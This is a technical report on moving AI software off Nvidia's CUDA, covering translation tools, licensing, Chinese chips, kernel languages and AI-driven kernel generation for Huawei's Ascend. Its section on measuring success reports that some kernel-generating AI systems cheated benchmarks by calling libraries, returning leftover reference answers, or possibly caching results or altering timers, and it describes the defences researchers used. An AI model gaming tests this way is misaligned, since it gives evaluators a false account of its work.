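HIPIFY, SYCLomatic and MUSIFY produce source code that the chip maker's own compiler then compiles, so conversion itself doesn't have to slow a program down, but programmers still have manual work to do afterward. People who never run HIPIFY can still depend on this kind of conversion, because PyTorch's developers use a similar script to build the framework's AMD version from its CUDA code. AMD continues to develop ROCm, the underlying platform. Its *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026), dated November 18, list updated support for PyTorch and new HIP functions.

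SCALE did not support PyTorch in mid-2026, although the company was working on it. SCALE is free for research, but commercial users need a paid license. For most AI developers, PyTorch's AMD back end already does more than SCALE or ZLUDA. Translators matter more for programs outside PyTorch and for custom kernels, and the kernels that AI laboratories tune most heavily are the most likely to contain PTX and matrix instructions.

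### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD's MI250

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes a port of V4-Flash to AMD's MI250, a chip from 2021, and shows how much work can remain once code compiles. Huang used four MI250s, each with two GPU dies, and SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Huang wrote new kernels and adapted AMD's libraries instead of using a translator.

DeepSeek stores the parameters of V4-Flash's experts as 4-bit numbers, and the MI250 has no matrix circuits for that format. The AMD software Huang started from targeted two newer generations of chips. Huang first had to add the MI250 as a target and fix how the software found its libraries.

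The model soon produced about 60 tokens per second, but its calculations were wrong. In the experts' first matrix multiplication, an AMD kernel returned zeros. Huang fixed that step by switching to a different kernel, but the second multiplication was still wrong. Huang traced where each output landed and found that the kernel shuffled blocks of 16 rows into the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. Rearranging the parameters once, when the model loads, cancels the shuffle without slowing generation. The corrected model ran at only 14 to 15 tokens per second.

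Other faults were easier to miss. A routine that picks the next token sometimes returned one that did not exist. In the attention code, every die read a set of parameters meant for the first die. Huang had been checking new kernels against the old attention kernel, so a match had not proved that the new kernels were correct.

Huang rewrote the experts' arithmetic to make the model faster. The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Doubling these values gives whole numbers, which the MI250 can multiply quickly as 8-bit integers. The new kernel converts parameters this way as it reads them and corrects the scale of the result afterward.

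Huang got the largest speedup, from about 25 to 60 tokens per second, by replacing AMD's standard library for combining results across dies with a routine in which each die reads the others' memory directly.

| Stage of the port | Tokens per second for one request |
|---|---|
| First fast version, with wrong results | about 60 |
| After the row order was corrected | 14–15 |
| Experts split differently, with less communication | about 20 |
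| Before direct memory reads | 25.5 |
| With direct memory reads | 60.2 |
| August 2026 | 74.5 |
| September 18, 2026, on eight dies instead of four | 88.6 |

Huang used different tests over time, so the table gives only a rough history of the gains. A later fix helped with long prompts. One kernel had been going through up to 262,144 positions in a conversation, even when most were empty. Skipping the empty ones raised throughput from 170 to 611 tokens per second in a test with 32 simultaneous requests.

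The final version generated 1,042 tokens per second for 32 simultaneous requests and 1,327 for 64, or about 21 for each user. It read prompts of about 8,000 tokens at 7,000 to 10,400 tokens per second. That is fast enough for a working service, but a rough calculation suggests that the chips could do more. The four MI250s can together read about 13 trillion bytes per second from memory. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, mostly stored in one byte or less, so if memory speed were the only limit, the chips could generate roughly 1,000 tokens per second for a single request. The port reached about 9 percent of that. No real system reaches the limit, and Huang attributes part of the shortfall to unpacking the 4-bit numbers, small matrices that leave the chip underused, and waits between layers. Huang did not run the same test on Nvidia's chips, so it remains unknown how much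 speed is lost by leaving CUDA.

Several reasonable ideas failed:

- Converting the 4-bit parameters to 8-bit integers in advance removed the unpacking but doubled the data to read, and one step slowed from 7.2 to 10.5 milliseconds.
- A kernel that used larger matrix instructions needed so much of the chip's fast storage that too few threads could run at once.
- Recording the whole prompt-reading phase and replaying it, a common way to cut delays, crashed because memory addresses had changed.
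- An earlier version had reached about 1,500 tokens per second by guessing several tokens ahead, but it skipped the experts for most of the guessed tokens, so it was no longer running the full model.

Huang checked the answers only narrowly, for example by testing whether the model still correctly completed a sentence about the capital of France. In a test with 16,000-token prompts, two of 16 responses began with a different token when Huang repeated the requests. The first request of an unfamiliar size could take more than 20 seconds because the software had to compile new kernels.

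SCALE and HIPIFY reduce dependence on Nvidia, but they don't give Chinese companies a chip outside American control. The MI250's total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,800, above the threshold of 4,800, so exporters need a license to send even this older chip to China. They also need one for AMD's newer data-center chips.

### Nvidia's license and AMD's retreat from ZLUDA

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the license agreement for CUDA, forbids users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of CUDA's tools to translate it for another company's platform. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) traced the clause to the 2021 online license. Nvidia later added it to the files that come with CUDA, starting with version 11.6.

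The clause fits ZLUDA best, since PTX is output from Nvidia's compiler. It is less clear whether translating PTX counts as reverse engineering, because Nvidia publishes a description of the language. HIPIFY and SCALE start from the developer's own source code, and Tom's Hardware considered recompiling such code legal. Spectral Compute maintains that SCALE respects the license. A separate, broader clause licenses the toolkit only for developing applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could try to use it against a developer who writes a program with CUDA's tools and then sells a version for AMD's chips.

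Nvidia can end a user's CUDA license if the user does not fix a violation within 30 days. It can also end the license by deciding to stop providing the toolkit in a country, after which users there must stop using CUDA and destroy their copies. These terms could provide leverage over software that does not depend on chip shipments, though enforcing them inside China would be difficult.

The known enforcement against ZLUDA came from AMD, not Nvidia. When the code became public in 2024, Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* revealed that AMD had secretly paid the developer, Andrzej Janik, for two years. AMD had approved the release by email, but its legal department later decided the email was not binding, and in August 2024 the company asked Janik to remove the code. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* linked the request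 to Nvidia's license clause, but Janik wrote at the time that he had received no threats or other communication from Nvidia.

Janik rebuilt ZLUDA from the code he had written before AMD got involved, and found an undisclosed sponsor. That funding has also ended. Version 6, released on June 29, 2026, improves PyTorch support, but the project is a weekend hobby again, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. Janik now works on what he enjoys most, including effects in old video games.

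### Chinese GPUs modeled on CUDA

Translation affects export controls more directly when the target is a Chinese chip. Moore Threads and MetaX sell GPUs with software that resembles CUDA, so that customers can port their existing CUDA code.

*首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), Moore Threads' prospectus for its Shanghai listing, presents the company's aim as GPU technology under Chinese control. Moore Threads claims a leading position in China but qualifies this by comparing itself with Nvidia in research strength and accumulated technology. It warns that a GPU maker needs everything from chip architecture to compilers, drivers and a complete software ecosystem, and that weakness in any of these limits the whole product. MUSIFY addresses only part of that list, but Tom's Hardware still counted it among the main alternatives to ZLUDA in mid-2026.

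In its annual report, MetaX (2026) calls its MXMACA software independent and highly compatible with CUDA, and presents the close fit between its software and chips as a competitive advantage. MetaX designs its chips but relies on outside factories to make them, so compatible software alone cannot increase its chip supply. Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker, bases its accelerator software largely on AMD's ROCm, so code already converted to HIP is easier to port to its chips.

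The legal risk depends on how each company achieves compatibility. Nvidia's translation clause concerns compiled output, so a tool that converts a customer's own source code, as MUSIFY appears to do, carries less risk than one that runs compiled CUDA programs.

Compatibility also forces these companies to keep up with Nvidia. Whenever Nvidia adds functions to CUDA or new matrix instructions to its chips, a compatible platform has to add equivalents before customers can port code that uses them. A Chinese buyer using such a platform can do without Nvidia's chips, but its programmers still write for an interface that Nvidia controls.

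## Frameworks and kernel languages that work across chips

Most AI developers write no CUDA code, because they work in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX and use kernels that others wrote. If a chipmaker supplies a good back end for the framework, developers' models can run on its chips without anyone translating CUDA code. Kernel languages such as Triton and TileLang extend this approach to developers who need to write kernels that the framework lacks.

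### How a framework hands work to a chip

When a program calls `torch.matmul(a, b)`, PyTorch's dispatcher looks up which code to run. Its table has a row for each operator and a column for each kind of device, plus columns for services such as automatic differentiation. During training, the dispatcher first runs the entry for automatic differentiation, which records the multiplication so that PyTorch can later work out how to adjust the model's parameters. It then runs the entry for the device that holds the matrices. AMD's version of PyTorch keeps the device name "cuda", so many scripts written for Nvidia's chips run unchanged.

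PyTorch has a spare backend slot, PrivateUse1, for chips that its main codebase does not support. A chipmaker can supply the code for this backend in a separate package and give the device its own name. Huawei does this with an adapter called torch_npu. A developer installs the package, imports it and moves the model to a device called "npu" instead of "cuda". PyTorch then calls kernels from Huawei's CANN software.

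Filling the column takes a lot of work because PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, counting variants. When an entry is missing, the program stops with an error or, if the adapter allows it, runs that operation on the CPU, which can be very slow. An H100 takes about 80 microseconds to read an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix of 16-bit numbers from memory and write back a result of the same size. Copying the matrix to the CPU over a 64-gigabyte-per-second connection takes about 2 milliseconds, and copying the result back takes just as long.

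Programs built on PyTorch need adapters too. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, has its own attention kernels and memory management, so a working PyTorch back end is not enough to run it. It accepts plugins that supply these parts for other chips, and the plugin for Ascend is kept in a separate repository.

A chipmaker that keeps its adapter outside the main codebase can release it without anyone's approval, but has to keep up with changes it does not control. Each version of torch_npu works with particular versions of PyTorch and CANN, so users may have to wait to use a new PyTorch feature. A change to PyTorch or vLLM can also break the adapter without failing any test in the main project. Maintainers of vLLM's Ascend plugin have to update it for changes in vLLM so often that they have automated the routine steps and use an AI agent for the rest. Their notes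 list the hard parts as understanding changes in vLLM's interfaces, adapting the plugin and diagnosing failed tests. AMD's back end is part of PyTorch's main codebase, so PyTorch's developers are more likely to notice when a change breaks it.

JAX, Google's framework, relies more on a compiler. It records a whole Python function as a graph of about a hundred kinds of basic operation, and the XLA compiler turns the graph into code for a TPU, GPU or CPU. Because XLA has the whole graph, it can combine neighboring operations and plan memory use across them. A chipmaker has far fewer operations to support than in PyTorch, but it has to write a compiler back end that makes the combined code fast. Google has written one for its TPUs, which outside companies also use.

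Developers who only need to move a finished model to another chip can use ONNX, a file format that stores the model's parameters and a graph of standard operators. A program such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime then assigns parts of the graph to the available back ends, including those for CUDA and CANN. This works well for models made of common operations, but a new kind of attention may have no standard operator. The format also does not include the scheduling and communication code that a large language model needs to serve many users quickly.

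### How TileLang multiplies two matrices

A framework's ready-made kernels waste time when a model performs many small operations in a row. Suppose it scales the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, adds a number to each entry and sets negative entries to zero. Three separate kernels on an H100 would take about 240 microseconds, nearly all of it spent moving data. A fused kernel, which combines all three steps, would take about 80. With ordinary PyTorch operators, DeepSeek's V4 would have needed hundreds of small kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company replaced most of them with fused kernels written in TileLang.

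TileLang is a Python-based kernel language that began at Peking University. The paper *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with a kernel of about 15 lines that multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices.

The programmer starts by dividing C into 64 tiles of 128 by 128 entries. A group of 128 threads computes each tile. `T.alloc_shared` reserves space in the chip's fast shared memory for a piece of A and a piece of B, each with 4,096 entries. `T.alloc_fragment` reserves space for the tile of C in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The programmer describes this space as one 128-by-128 block, and the compiler assigns 128 of its entries to each thread.

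Each group then loops 32 times. Each time, `T.copy` loads the next piece of A and of B, `T.gemm` multiplies them, and the threads add the product to the tile of C. After the loop, another `T.copy` writes the tile to main memory.

If the threads waited for each copy before multiplying, the arithmetic units would often be idle. To avoid this, the programmer writes the loop as `T.Pipelined` and chooses a number of stages. With three stages, the chip can fetch data for later steps while it multiplies the current data. The compiler implements this differently on each chip. For Nvidia's A100, it inserts instructions that copy data in the background, and for the H100, it assigns some threads to move data and others to compute. AMD's chips have their own background copy instructions.

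The compiler converts the Python code into the intermediate form of TVM, an older open-source compiler project. It then assigns data to threads, arranges the pipeline and produces CUDA C++ for Nvidia's chips or HIP C++ for AMD's. The chipmaker's own compiler compiles that C++, so a TileLang kernel on an Nvidia GPU still passes through Nvidia's tools. `T.gemm` also relies on chipmakers' code, calling Nvidia's CUTLASS library on Nvidia GPUs and either AMD's library or hand-written HIP on AMD GPUs.

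Huawei's Ascend chips need a different final stage, and the TileLang project announced two back ends for them in September 2025. According to AscendNPU IR's developer guide *TileLang接入*, one goes through AscendNPU IR itself, an intermediate form of code for Huawei's processors. The other goes through Ascend C, Huawei's C++-based kernel language, together with a lower-level instruction layer called PTO.

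Triton, which Philippe Tillet published in 2019 and developed further at OpenAI, also lets programmers work with tiles in Python. A Triton programmer calculates a tile's memory addresses, loads the tile, does the arithmetic and stores the result. The compiler decides what goes into shared memory and which thread handles which entry. Triton programmers can set the number of pipeline stages but cannot design the pipeline themselves. TileLang lets programmers control memory, threads and the pipeline, and insert PTX. This control can make a kernel faster, but a TileLang kernel that contains PTX runs only on Nvidia's chips.

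### Code length and speed

Kernel languages can make code much shorter. *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) compares implementations of attention. The flash_attn library for Nvidia's chips had about 69,000 lines, and its AMD counterpart had 52,000. Getting top speed on AMD's MI250 had required manual changes to more than 40 percent of the original library. A plain PyTorch version had 29 lines but ran 6 to 13 times slower than the two libraries. The paper's Triton version had 1,100 lines, and the same code ran on both an Nvidia A100 and the MI250. It reached at least 78 percent of the libraries' speed and at best was 2.3 times as fast. The libraries cover more situations than the Triton kernel, so the difference in length overstates the saving.

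Wang and colleagues measured TileLang's speed on matrix multiplication. A value above 1 means that TileLang was faster.

| Chip | TileLang's speed relative to the chipmaker's library | Relative to Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.04 | 1.25 |

TileLang thus roughly matched libraries that chipmakers had tuned for years, though partly because `T.gemm` uses some of the chipmakers' own code. In a harder test, on the compressed form of attention that DeepSeek uses, about 70 lines of TileLang reached up to 98 percent of the speed of DeepSeek's hand-optimized kernel on the H100 and 95 percent of the speed of AMD's on the MI300X. For ordinary attention on the H100, TileLang was on average 1.36 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, a leading hand-written library. Most of that advantage came from short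 texts, for which FlashAttention-3's fixed tile sizes are a poor fit. With about 8,000 tokens, the two were close in speed.

DeepSeek has since improved TileLang for its own use. Before launching a kernel, the CPU checks that the data have the right type and shape. In Python, this took tens or hundreds of microseconds, longer than many small kernels take to run. DeepSeek moved the checks into compiled code and cut the time to less than one microsecond. It also changed TileLang so that its kernels can reproduce the results of hand-written CUDA kernels bit for bit, so an engineer who replaces a CUDA kernel can check the new one against it exactly.

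### Why a kernel that runs everywhere still needs tuning

The TileLang example divides its work into 64 tiles, but an H100 has 132 processing units, so more than half would be idle. Shrinking the tiles to 64 by 64 entries would produce 256 of them, enough to keep nearly all the units busy for two rounds. However, these smaller tiles would double the data traffic, because each number the chip loads would be used in half as many multiplications. The best tile size therefore depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

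Ringlein and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by running each of their two GPUs with the best Triton settings for the other. Speed fell by at least 20 percent and sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and some settings did not work at all. Their kernel did well on both chips only because they tuned it separately for each, allowing up to 24 hours per chip.

Triton can automate this search. According to *tritonBLAS* (2025), the first time a program calls a kernel with inputs of a new kind, Triton compiles every setting on a list the programmer has supplied and times each one on the chip. Few developers used the feature when Ringlein and colleagues looked, and it was active in seven of vLLM's 57 Triton kernels and none of SGLang's 13. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) attributes this mainly to overhead, because the search delays the program and Triton discarded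 the results when the program ended. Developers also cared mainly about speed on Nvidia's chips. *tritonBLAS* avoids the search by calculating good settings from a model of the chip, but someone has to build that model for each chip, and the first was for AMD's MI300X.

Tuning still takes much less work than rewriting. Moving a Triton kernel from Nvidia to AMD may mean changing a few numbers, while moving flash_attn means changing tens of thousands of lines.

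### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia introduced its own tile-based system, CUDA Tile, in late 2025. Developers write kernels in a Python-based language called cuTile, which Nvidia's tools compile into a new virtual instruction set, Tile IR. Nvidia's *Focus on Your Algorithm* compares Tile IR's role to that of PTX and promises that code will work with current and future generations of the company's matrix circuits. It also invites developers of other languages to make their compilers produce Tile IR. *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026), a slide presentation, states that "cuTile kernels are CUDA kernels." CUDA Tile makes it easier to move code between generations of Nvidia's chips, but not to another company's chips.

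Performance varied even among Nvidia's own chips. Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same cuTile attention kernel on two Blackwell chips. On the B200, a data-center chip, it was 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a 2023 library that was not written for Blackwell. On the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, it reached 53 percent of FlashAttention-2's speed. For matrix multiplication, 22 lines of cuTile achieved 52 to 79 percent of cuBLAS's speed. Triton achieved 62 to 101 percent across three GPUs, including an H100, which cuTile did not support. The researchers used the same Triton code on each GPU but let Triton choose among 18 settings. Nvidia now lists the older Ampere and Ada generations as cuTile targets along with Blackwell.

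Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TileBench*, compared Triton and cuTile more broadly, using 45 operators on a B200. They wrote each operator in both languages, using similar algorithms, and tuned both versions. On average, Triton was 2.02 times as fast as PyTorch, and cuTile was 1.58 times as fast. Triton was faster than cuTile on 37 operators, though the difference was 10 percent or less on 17 of the 45. PyTorch could still be faster when it passed the work to cuBLAS or cuDNN.

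The gaps came largely from the compilers. In one operator that moves data to scattered positions, cuTile executed 17 times as many instructions as Triton. Much of the excess came from calculating rows and columns. Triton replaced the divisions in these calculations with faster multiplications, while cuTile used long routines that guard against negative numbers, which could not occur there. In large matrix multiplications, however, cuTile was up to 1.55 times as fast as Triton, because it could use bigger tiles and load less data.

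Tuned Triton kernels ran on average only 1.18 times as fast as those with sensible default settings, and tuned cuTile kernels 1.22 times as fast. Even after tuning, only seven of the 45 Triton operators and five of the cuTile ones reached 80 percent of the speed that the chip's arithmetic and memory allow. A newer back end for a less common chip probably falls further short of its hardware's limits than these good compilers do on Nvidia's chips.

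### DeepSeek and Huawei's release of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published a set of programming tools for Ascend, which it had developed with Huawei's help. As 杨 reported in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (2026), the release included an Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries:

- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- DeepEP moves data between chips.
- TileKernels covers routine vector calculations and memory operations.
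- FlashMLA computes sparse attention, which speeds up work on long texts.
- DeepSelect picks out the data that a later step needs.

All of them correspond to tools that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia's chips. The two companies also worked together on a system that links 128 Ascend 950 chips, tuning both computation and communication for it.

DeepSeek's announcement, quoted by 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, presents TileLang as the first step toward a software ecosystem under Chinese control. According to DeepSeek, TileLang is simpler than CUDA and, unlike similar languages, can reach the hardware's limit. Most of the operators used to train the V4 models are written in it. DeepSeek also reported that the libraries came close to the hardware's limit on Ascend in several key tests.

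The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, summed up the release by claiming that one set of code can run on every chip. DeepSeek claimed only that every TileLang operator it uses in training has a corresponding high-performance implementation on Ascend, which leaves room for separate code. DeepGEMM and DeepEP do have separate repositories for Ascend. The tools also build on Huawei's CANN software (Uko, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, 2026), so a company that adopts them can do without Nvidia but needs Huawei.

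SemiAnalysis tested an Ascend 950PR three weeks later. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their measurements also show why kernels need tuning for this chip. In one test, the time per memory read rose gradually to 182 nanoseconds as they increased the number of parallel tasks to 56, then jumped to 391 nanoseconds at 64. Their chip appears to have 56 vector cores, which handle arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, so the extra tasks had to wait for a second round. Huawei makes versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory and cache, so a division of work that suits one version may work poorly on another.

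DeepSeek followed up in December by releasing the code it uses in production to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies can now start from these kernels instead of writing their own.

### FlagOS and the many Chinese chips

DeepSeek's release helps users of Ascend, but China has many other chipmakers, each with its own software. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research institute, is trying to serve them all with FlagOS, an open-source project. Its operator library, FlagGems, contains Triton versions of common PyTorch operators and registers them with PyTorch's dispatcher, so a model can use them without changes to its code. FlagTree, a compiler based on Triton, has back ends for chips from companies including Huawei, Moore Threads, MetaX and Cambricon. FlagCX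 gives programs a common way to call the chipmakers' communication libraries.

A shared library could greatly reduce the number of kernels chipmakers have to write. If ten chipmakers each wrote their own kernels for 200 operators, they would need 2,000 kernels, whereas with a shared library they would need 200 kernels and ten compiler back ends. They may still need good settings for up to 2,000 combinations of operator and chip, however, and FlagGems keeps separate tuning files and some specialized kernels for different chipmakers.

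At a FlagOS forum in 2026, Huawei researchers Comblik, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues presented *How Well Does Graph Superoptimization Transfer?*, which directly tests how well optimization carries over to Huawei's Ascend chips. They distinguish functional portability, where a program runs correctly on a new chip, from performance portability, where it also runs fast. They adapted Mirage, a program that searches automatically for fast kernels on Nvidia GPUs, to produce Triton code for the Ascend 910B3.

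The adapted program produced working kernels, but their speed depended heavily on the size of the data. For matrix multiplication, the kernels took about 40 percent less time than hand-written Triton kernels at the three smallest sizes, but 2.3 and 2.9 times as long at the two largest. Kernels that combined matrix multiplication with normalization, a step that rescales the data, ran faster than the comparison code at all seven sizes, but this was an easier comparison because a DeepSeek model had written that code.

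Mirage still organized work as if for a GPU. It often launched 64 tasks although the 910B3 could run only 40 at once, and it did not account for the size of one of the chip's fast memories. Correcting the number of tasks did not fix the slowdown on large matrices. Mirage's Triton version also lacked the step its CUDA version has for combining operations.

Supporting Ascend is harder than supporting another GPU because programmers have to plan more of the work themselves. When a group of threads on a GPU waits for data, the hardware switches to another group. An Ascend chip has separate units for moving data, multiplying matrices and doing vector arithmetic, and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that the tiling plan has to coordinate them. Better planning can speed up even well-studied kernels. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that better tiling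 alone cut matrix multiplication time on Ascend by 6.55 percent.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) also points out that each new family of models brings kinds of attention and expert routing that engineers have to tile and schedule again for Ascend. In xLLM, an open-source program for serving models, the TileLang kernels for Ascend are in their own directory, and separate code connects them to the rest of the program. Engineers who know TileLang can work on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which makes leaving CUDA easier, but a laboratory that uses both has to do the tuning twice.

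## Using AI to write and port kernels

Few engineers can write and tune kernels for a second kind of chip, but language models can now do much of this work. Researchers have built systems in which a model writes a kernel, tests it on the target chip and revises it until it is fast enough.

### How the loop works

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, describe a typical loop. Their system, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, starts with an operation written in PyTorch. The model edits files and runs commands much as a programmer would:

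1. It profiles the PyTorch version to find out what takes the most time.
2. It writes a CUDA kernel to replace the slow part, along with the code that lets PyTorch call it.
3. It compiles the kernel and runs it on a GPU. One script compares the outputs with PyTorch's, and another measures the speed.
4. If the kernel doesn't compile, gives wrong numbers or is too slow, the model reads the error messages or timings and goes back to step 2.

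The loop ends when the kernel is correct and at least 5 percent faster than the code from torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. The model can take up to 200 turns.

Other systems search more widely. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes one from Meta that keeps a tree of attempts, so it can return to an earlier version when a series of changes fails to improve the kernel. It ranks kernels by speed and gives incorrect ones a score of zero.

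### Measuring success, and cheating

Researchers usually report correctness and speedup. Correctness is the share of tasks for which the system produces a kernel whose outputs match a reference. Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's. *KernelZero* (2026) also reports the share of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup over PyTorch exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 2x. The most common test for Nvidia's chips, KernelBench, has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 combinations of operations and 50 larger parts of models or whole models.

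Both scores depend on how the test is designed. A correct kernel rarely matches the reference to the last digit, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. Tests therefore allow some error, and *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) found that the usual tolerance of 0.01 let some incorrect kernels pass. With that tolerance, a kernel can pass even if it returns zero wherever the right answer is 0.005. Speedups depend on the baseline. CUDA Agent's kernels were on average 2.60 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile.

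A system that searches for a high score may also find ways to cheat. Gao and colleagues describe two seen on KernelBench. Some submissions called Nvidia's cuBLAS library instead of doing the work in their own kernel. Others did no computation and returned memory that still held the reference answer. A program could also store answers from earlier runs, delay the computation until the timer stops, or alter the timer.

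Dai and colleagues locked the test scripts, blocked PyTorch's ready-made functions, checked each kernel on five random inputs and gave the model no web access. These measures rule out the known tricks, but a kernel that fails only on unusual sizes or values could still pass.

### Why Ascend is harder than CUDA

AI models have been trained on far more public code for CUDA than for Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language. In *MultiKernelBench* (2025), the best model wrote a correct Ascend C kernel on the first try for only 2.5 percent of tasks. Most failures were compilation errors. Newer models had the same difficulty. *From Experience to Expertise* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that GPT-5.2 solved 92 percent of KernelBench's simplest tasks correctly in CUDA but only 14 percent in Ascend C.

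Ascend C also leaves more for the programmer to specify. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge et al., 2026) describes how a kernel has to copy data into on-chip buffers, compute, and copy the results back, with queues to pass data between stages. The buffers have to align with 32-byte boundaries. A row of 1,001 16-bit numbers takes 2,002 bytes, so the programmer has to add 14 bytes of padding and keep them out of the result.

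An Ascend operator also has two parts. A host program on the CPU decides how to divide the data, and a kernel on the chip processes the pieces. If the two use different sizes for the same buffer, the operator can fail even though each part looks reasonable. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from CAKE, Huawei's system for generating operators. One of its operators worked on the development chip but failed 12 of 20 official test cases on another Ascend chip, because the host program's buffer size calculation did not match the kernel's layout. CAKE fixed this by having both parts take the layout from the same file.

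### Three ways to make up for the missing code

AscendCraft has the model first write the kernel in a small language that resembles Triton and is easier to write than Ascend C, using expert examples of similar operations. The model still has to plan the tiles, buffers and stages, but it can ignore details such as padding. It then translates the program into Ascend C in several steps. In a test on 52 kernels, 98.1 percent compiled and 90.4 percent were correct, but only 46.2 percent were at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on Ascend. The system also wrote correct versions of two new operations on the first try, which ran at 6.6 and 3.0 times PyTorch's speed. A programmer working with language models later more than doubled these figures, to 15.9 and 7.2.

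*AscendKernelGen* (Cao and Zhai, 2026) trains the model itself, first on worked examples of Ascend programming and then on feedback from running its kernels. On moderately complex kernels, the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from zero to 95.5 percent, and correctness rose from zero to 64.3 percent. Gao and colleagues point out that many of the test's tasks use only one input size, so a kernel that works only for that size can pass.

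SAGE, a system by Fan and colleagues, adds a memory to the model without changing the model itself. After each task, SAGE stores notes on what it has learned, such as how to fix a particular compiler error. When it retrieves these notes for a later task, the model has to record which ones it used. SAGE raises the value of notes that contributed to a correct or faster kernel and lowers the value of those the model didn't use. Notes that help with several operators become general rules, which SAGE gives the model for every task.

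With the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and up to 30 attempts per operator, SAGE produced correct kernels for 84 of 88 operators, compared with 37 for the same model without a memory. Of the 84 correct kernels, 73 were faster than the versions in Huawei's PyTorch adapter. Among the 16 hardest operators that SAGE solved, speeds ranged from 0.38 to 71 times the adapter's, with a median of 1.54.

The choice of model also mattered. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAGE solved 57 of the 88 operators. On a separate set of 16 more complex operators, GLM-5.2 solved 11 and its successor, GLM-5.3, solved 13. GLM-5.3's sparse attention kernel ran 44 times as fast as the adapter's version, while GLM-5.2's ran 23 times as fast. Speedups that large suggest the adapter's version was a weak baseline. Fan and colleagues did not test the long searches that very large fused kernels require.

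### CANN Bench and the distance from the hardware's limits

Gao and colleagues published CANN Bench in July 2026 to give developers a common test for Ascend. It contains 53 operators, with 20 public test cases for each. Another 80 cases per operator are hidden on Huawei's servers so that a system cannot tailor its kernels to them. At least half of the public cases for each operator have sizes, often prime numbers, that don't divide evenly into tiles. The inputs also include infinities and very large numbers.

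An operator earns 20 points for compiling, up to 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed. The speed score compares the kernel's running time with that of Huawei's existing implementation (the baseline) and with the shortest time the hardware theoretically allows (the limit).

speed score = (baseline − limit) ÷ [(kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit)]

If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 80 ÷ 160, or 0.5, and one that takes 60 scores 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. A kernel at the limit scores 1. Gao and colleagues calculate the limit by assuming that all of the chip's units work at full speed and at the same time, so the unit that takes longest to finish determines the total. In 63 percent of the public cases, that unit moves data and does no arithmetic.

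The July paper describes the test but reports no results for any model. Pan and colleagues reported some results in October for CAKE on Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR. CAKE uses existing language models, and their paper identifies the one in its worked examples only as "FrontierModel-A".

| Level | Operators | Examples | Hidden cases passed | Score on public cases | Score on hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
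| 1 | 8 | GELU, sigmoid | 100% | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| 2 | 16 | Softmax, normalization | 99.2% | 82.1 | 80.3 |
| 3 | 21 | Convolution, grouped matrix multiplication | 98.2% | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| 4 | 8 | Sparse attention, LSTM | 94.8% | 74.1 | 63.3 |

CAKE passed all the public cases and 98.3 percent of the hidden ones, though only 38 of the 53 operators passed every hidden case. On average, its kernels were 1.33 times as fast as the baseline.

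The scores also show roughly how far the kernels were from the hardware's limits. The average on public cases was 79.3. Since every kernel compiled and passed, 50 points came from compiling and correctness, and the remaining 29.3 correspond to an average speed score of 0.59. In the example above, a kernel with that score would take about 76 microseconds, against a baseline of 100 and a limit of 20. On the hidden cases at level 4, the same calculation gives an average speed score of only about 0.31 for the cases that passed, and a kernel with that score would take almost twice as long as the baseline. CAKE can write correct versions of most of the hardest operators, but Huawei's own versions are often faster.

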